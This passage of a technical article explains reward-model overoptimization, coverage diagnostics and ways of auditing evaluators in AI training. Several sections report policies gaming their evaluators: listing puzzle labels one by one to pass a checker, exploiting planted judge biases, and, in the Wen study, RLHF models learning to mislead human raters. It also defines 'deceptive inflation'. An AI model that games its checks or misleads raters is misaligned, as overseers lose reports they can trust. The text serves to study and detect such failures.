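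In general, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). Halving b to 0.125 doubles the best achievable reward and moves the peak from a KL of 4 to a KL of 16. In the experiments, b was smaller for larger reward models, so they could withstand more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstood optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. These reward models all had the same architecture and source of labels, so this finding does not contradict the weak correlations other researchers found among more varied reward models.

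The two constants roughly correspond to different kinds of error. If the evaluator's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then among outputs with a given score the true reward is on average

score × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise),

with both measured from their averages. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real. The true reward then keeps rising along with the score, only more slowly, so noise of this kind lowers a but cannot cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to features that went with quality in the training data and stop doing so further out, such as length when answers are already long.

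Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, and also far more before the true reward fell. A developer therefore cannot apply a safe KL limit from one method to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the true reward against the evaluator's score. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it ended the run at a lower KL but did not raise the true reward at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings, and Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty helped when combined with cautious ensembles.

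The same rise and fall in quality occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two similar methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, most models peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, although a curve of the best-of-n type fitted about equally well. Among models of the same size, quality had no visible relation to how accurately a policy's own probabilities ranked the training preferences.

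### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Their model assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy has a KL budget of K. Only a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true reward over the starting model is then at most

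σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The term with K arises because raising a normal distribution's average by g standard deviations takes a KL divergence of at least g²/2. A KL limit of K therefore allows a rise of at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with a perfect evaluator.

The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and provide no information about other responses. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM responses. The highest of m normally distributed values is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

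If p is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7 and the gain is at most 4.2σ. Raising the KL above 8.7 cannot increase this limit, and ten times as many comparisons would increase it only to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that a developer should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

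The bound is nearly reachable if the developer can choose which responses to compare. Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of those responses. As the budget and the dataset grow, the resulting policy gets arbitrarily close to the KL part of the bound. It comes only within a factor of √2 of the data part if p stays fixed, because it chooses from about p√(2M) relevant responses instead of 2pM. The gap can be larger with realistic amounts of data. In the example with 300,000 comparisons, the formula for this construction gives 2.0σ, about half the upper bound.

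Noisy labels do not change the upper bound. A policy can still reach the same growth rate with them because random errors average out over many comparisons.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 outputs. They also reweighted the same outputs as an ideal KL-penalized policy would. A straight line fitted to the peak reward as a function of √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variance with clean labels and about 95–96% when noise reversed a third of the labels.

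The fit is strong evidence that the returns on more data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in best-of-n results, log M explained 99.0%, and √M only 80.3%. Over this range of data, √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related, so a fit to ten reward models can barely distinguish them. Each line also had two free constants, so the experiments tested the shape of the bound but not its height.

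The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. The true rewards were somewhat skewed in the four prompts they examined, but the formula still fitted well. They have not yet tested the formula on policies trained with reinforcement learning or on human preferences.

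The bound implies only that KL beyond a certain point brings no further benefit, so it also does not explain why the true reward falls after its peak. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the evaluator scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so a larger KL budget never does harm. Real reward models, by contrast, often give too high a score to responses unlike any in their data. A developer can use the bound to estimate how much improvement a dataset could support, but still needs trusted checks on the policy's current outputs to find the point where a particular run starts to get worse.

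## Finding out what limits a particular policy

A policy may be disappointing because its evaluator is poor, or because the policy rarely produces good outputs for the evaluator to find. These problems need different fixes. A developer with a trusted way to check outputs can tell them apart using a few hundred prompts.

### Measuring coverage

The first step is to find out what the model can produce, whatever scores the evaluator gives. The developer draws n outputs for each prompt and applies the trusted check to them. If c of the n are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

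1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The average over all prompts is the coverage at k, which most papers call pass@k. For example, a prompt with 2 correct outputs out of 64 contributes 24% at k = 8.

Lucky guesses can inflate this figure. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 64 random guesses almost always include the right letter, so the trusted check has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a model's solutions to the grade-school maths problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of these 25 problems, so guessing explained little of its coverage there.

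Measuring coverage under a tighter length limit than the policy will have in use has the opposite effect, making the model look weaker than it is. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. On problems where training had helped most under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems. Under the shorter limit, they had often run out of tokens before giving an answer.

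### Comparing the evaluator's choice with the best available output

In the second step, the evaluator picks one of the same n outputs for each prompt, and the trusted check shows whether the pick is correct. A perfect evaluator would succeed on every prompt with at least one correct output, so the difference between coverage and the evaluator's success rate is the share of prompts where it picked a wrong output although a correct one was available.

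Here are two invented cases, each with 200 prompts and 64 outputs per prompt.

| Result for a prompt | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator picks a correct output | 66% | 63% |
| A correct output exists, but the evaluator picks a wrong one | 19% | 2% |
| None of the 64 outputs is correct | 15% | 35% |
| Coverage | 85% | 65% |

The two systems perform almost equally well, but different components limit them. In case A, selection errors lower accuracy by 19 points, so a better evaluator could raise it from 66% to as much as 85% without any change to the model. In case B, a perfect evaluator would add only two points, so the generator limits accuracy. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the loss from selection errors is about 14 to 25 points in case A and about 1 to 5 points in case B, which is precise enough to decide which component to improve.

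The developer can repeat the comparison at smaller n to see whether more outputs would help. If coverage keeps rising while the evaluator's success rate stays level, selection has probably reached the limit given by the best-of-n formula, and further outputs waste compute. If both are still rising, drawing more outputs may be the easiest improvement.

Checking all 12,800 outputs may be impractical. The developer can follow the evaluator's success rate at every n up to 64 by checking only the outputs that score higher than all earlier ones for the same prompt. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) point out in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* that, if there are no ties, the kth output does so with probability 1/k. For 64 outputs, that makes an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.7 checks per prompt, or about 950 for all 200 prompts. Measuring coverage takes more checks, because the developer has to check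 all 64 outputs to show that a prompt has no correct one. In case B, the 70 prompts without a correct output would take 4,480 checks.

Choosing the best n after seeing the whole curve introduces another error, because that n may look best by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo calculated how many outputs are needed for an error band that covers the whole curve at once. For 100 questions, 6,400 outputs give an unbiased estimate at every n up to 64. With a standard design, it takes 192,000 outputs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all 64 estimates are accurate to within about three points.

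Sarkar and Baichoo reduced this to 79,133 in a new study by running the selection once on every question in each round and comparing the rounds in pairs. If the evaluator picks correctly with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so questions it always gets right or always gets wrong add no uncertainty. Choosing the n with the highest lower limit is then at most about six points worse than the best choice. This guarantee applies only to the benchmark's own questions, and extending it to new questions from the same source takes much more than 79,133. Many developers can skip this work, because the typical curve in 185 other sets of scored outputs came within about three points of its best value by n = 10.

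### Auditing the winners

If selection errors do a lot of harm, the next step is to read the wrong outputs that the evaluator picked (38 in case A) and the highest-scored outputs overall. A shared feature, such as unusual length or a stock phrase, suggests a systematic error that a policy might learn to exploit. If the developer finds no pattern, the errors may be closer to random, and a second independent verdict may remove some of them.

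A developer can test a suspected pattern by rephrasing the winning outputs without changing their content, then scoring them again. Any score lost this way depended on style. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy trained on a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

An audit can also show where repairs would help most. Gupta and Joshi report in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that checking 16 sample programs per task was enough to find the weakest tests, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the mistaken rewards.

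### Consulting an evaluator of a different origin

An audit by hand covers few outputs, so the fourth step is to score many more with evaluators that played no part in training or selection. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies. They argue that a verifier should be judged by how much the policy trained on it improves. Researchers seldom report that improvement because each measurement requires a training run, so they report the verifier's agreement with human labels instead. That agreement may not hold for the movements that become common through training.

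The survey proposes scoring the first and last versions of a policy with the training evaluator and with a panel of other evaluators, then calculating

gain according to the panel / gain according to the training evaluator.

Suppose the training evaluator accepts 50% of outputs at the start and 80% at the end, while the panel accepts 50% and then 59%. The panel confirms 9 of the 30 percentage points gained, a ratio of 0.3. A negative ratio would mean that the policy had become worse by the panel's standard. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains, because the ratio is unstable when the training evaluator's gain is small. They know of no such measurement in robotics.

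The panel is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the training evaluator's. Kohli found that language models from different companies share many errors, so a panel for a coding policy should include a program that runs the code or a person who uses it, not just more language models.

### Checks during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs correct outputs, but it also needs rewards that differ between attempts. If a model solves a prompt 2% of the time, 64 attempts will include a correct one 73% of the time, but 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain none. A prompt can therefore count as covered and still contribute almost nothing to the policy's training.

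The fifth step is to measure how often all the rewards in a group are equal, then apply the trusted check to some of those groups.

| Rewards in the group | Trusted check | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | No output is correct | Easier prompts, partial credit or a better starting model |
| All 0 | Some outputs are correct | The evaluator's false negatives |
| All 1 | Every output is correct | Harder prompts |
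| All 1 | Some outputs are wrong | The evaluator's false positives |

For graded rewards, the developer can instead check whether the rewards within a group differ by more than the evaluator's random errors would produce.

The last step is to track the true reward alongside the training reward by regularly applying the trusted check to a fresh sample of outputs. If both rise, training is working. If the training reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the evaluator. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on logic puzzles in which the two rewards diverged from about step 250. The policy was supposed to find a general rule, but the evaluator program checked only the labels that the rule assigned to examples, so the policy listed the labels one by one.

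Published results often leave out the numbers needed for this diagnosis. Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol of October 2026 asks researchers to give:

- both of the verifier's error rates, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training
- the true reward beside the training reward, for the final version of the policy as well as the best one
- coverage beside single-attempt accuracy
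- results from several random seeds, and results for individual problems.

Wan and colleagues propose a similar list for robotics and add a deliberate search for outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### How firm a limit coverage is

In case B, the model produced no correct output for 35% of prompts, so selecting among its outputs cannot solve them. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning could.

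Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually doesn't teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They compared models before and after RLVR on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The starting models also already assigned high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it can already do (often called *sharpening*) but reduces the range of problems it can solve. Training a model to copy a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

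Yang found that the 20 published models solved few problems their starting models couldn't. A problem counted as newly solved only if the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. Yang then subtracted the problems that only the starting model had solved, counted the same way, because chance alone can make problems look newly solved. The net contribution to accuracy was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 attempts include a correct answer 47% of the time, so two such runs of the same model would disagree on about half of these problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still looked newly solved after Yang drew more answers or read the solutions.

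A decline in average coverage can also hide new abilities, according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A model that solves a prompt with probability p has coverage 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ on that prompt. If p is one in eight, coverage at k = 256 is already almost 100%, so further training on the prompt can hardly raise it. But that training makes the policy's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with ordinary RLVR solved some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the starting model had solved.

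They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on prompts where all eight attempts had failed. The updates could only make wrong answers less likely, yet coverage at 256 attempts rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. The method they built on this idea raised coverage from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, coverage changed by less than half a percentage point. These results are stronger evidence that the method preserves coverage than that it increases it.

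Larger gains have come from less familiar tasks. *AuXSpec*, a paper from November 2026, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The paper reports that, within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. But the gap between the two models was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 points at 256.

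The strongest case against a fixed limit comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions written in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because every attempt earned zero. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the problems for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

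In this experiment, the starting model's coverage limited the trained policy only when the evaluator could not recognize partial progress. With partial credit alone, progress soon stalled. The researchers saw the same sudden rise with other models and other kinds of problems, but the trained models did much worse on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. None of the resulting models had higher coverage at 128 attempts on the original range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could sometimes solve, raised coverage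 on longer problems, including ones with 15 to 20 operations that the starting model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning is therefore likely to sharpen existing ability on standard maths, which models have already seen a lot of, and more likely to add new ability on problems just beyond those a model has practised.

Even then, the model may need some earlier exposure to the required skill. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could solve individual subproblems still needed training on chains of two before reinforcement learning could teach it to solve chains of three to five.

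When a model uses tools, training may also let it solve problems it could not solve before. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, with 64 attempts at each. The trained model solved five questions that the original model had not, and failed one that the original had solved. They regard this as a real extension of what the model can do, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. The split was the same on questions with two independent searches, so these counts do not show that training helps more when one search depends on another.

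Coverage is thus a hard limit for best-of-n, while low coverage is a warning sign for reinforcement learning. The developer in case B could try partial credit or easier versions of the unsolved prompts, then measure coverage again on held-out prompts with the same number of attempts and length limit. Sampling the starting model a second time would show how many newly solved prompts to expect by chance.

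### When no trusted check exists

There may be no trusted way to check a long research report or a ten-year business plan. The best evidence about such tasks comes from experiments in which researchers knew the correct answers but the evaluators did not.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each output, which was either an answer to a question about a long text or a solution to a programming problem. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. The researchers had not trained the models to mislead anyone. Without the correct answers to check against, the higher approval would have looked like better performance on the tasks.

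Stronger judges can fail in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies on language-model judges, then graded them with a separate "gold" judge. When the training judges did not reason before deciding, the policies learned to exploit them, and the gold judge's grades could show this. When the training judges did reason, the policies' outputs got undeservedly high scores from both the training judges and the gold judge, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

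A second evaluator is therefore more informative when it rejects outputs that the training evaluator accepts, because at least one of the two is wrong and the developer knows which outputs to examine. If it also accepts them, the policy may have improved, or both evaluators may be missing the same errors.

Scott Emmons, a co-author of a mathematical analysis of this problem, explained its main theorem to Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. It concerns people who see only part of what an AI system does. On average,

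reward they believe in = true reward + overestimation − underestimation.

Suppose a policy earns the highest possible believed reward but is not truly the best. Its true reward is lower than the best policy's, but its believed reward is at least as high. People must therefore overestimate its reward more, underestimate it less, or both. Emmons and his co-authors call the greater overestimation *deceptive inflation* and the smaller underestimation *overjustification*. In his example, parents tell a child to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the sofa is deceptive inflation. Repeatedly carrying the broom past his parents so that they see him working is overjustification, because it slows the cleaning and disturbs them. Neither definition requires intention, since a policy can learn both behaviours by trial and error.

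These results support the recognition version of the ceiling claim for policies trained hard on an evaluator's approval. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters could detect how convincing an answer looked but not whether it was correct, and training improved only the first. But the raters were limited partly by time and information, so people with a day to test the programs might have caught the errors they missed.

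Developers can give a few outputs to experts who have much more time and can see the policy's full record of actions, then compare their verdicts with those of the ordinary raters. They can also run the same training recipe on similar tasks with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did. If the recipe produces persuasive errors there, it probably also produces them on the tasks that nobody can check.

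A developer can also plant a known flaw in the evaluator and see whether an audit finds policies that exploit it. Gupta and Joshi tested eight planted biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six runs. This test shows whether the audit can catch that kind of exploit, though real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

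None of these methods reveals a mistake in the standard itself. In Gupta and Joshi's medical training runs, a judge scored answers against a written list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, that share did not rise, but judges who did not use the list still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria left out much of what made an answer good.
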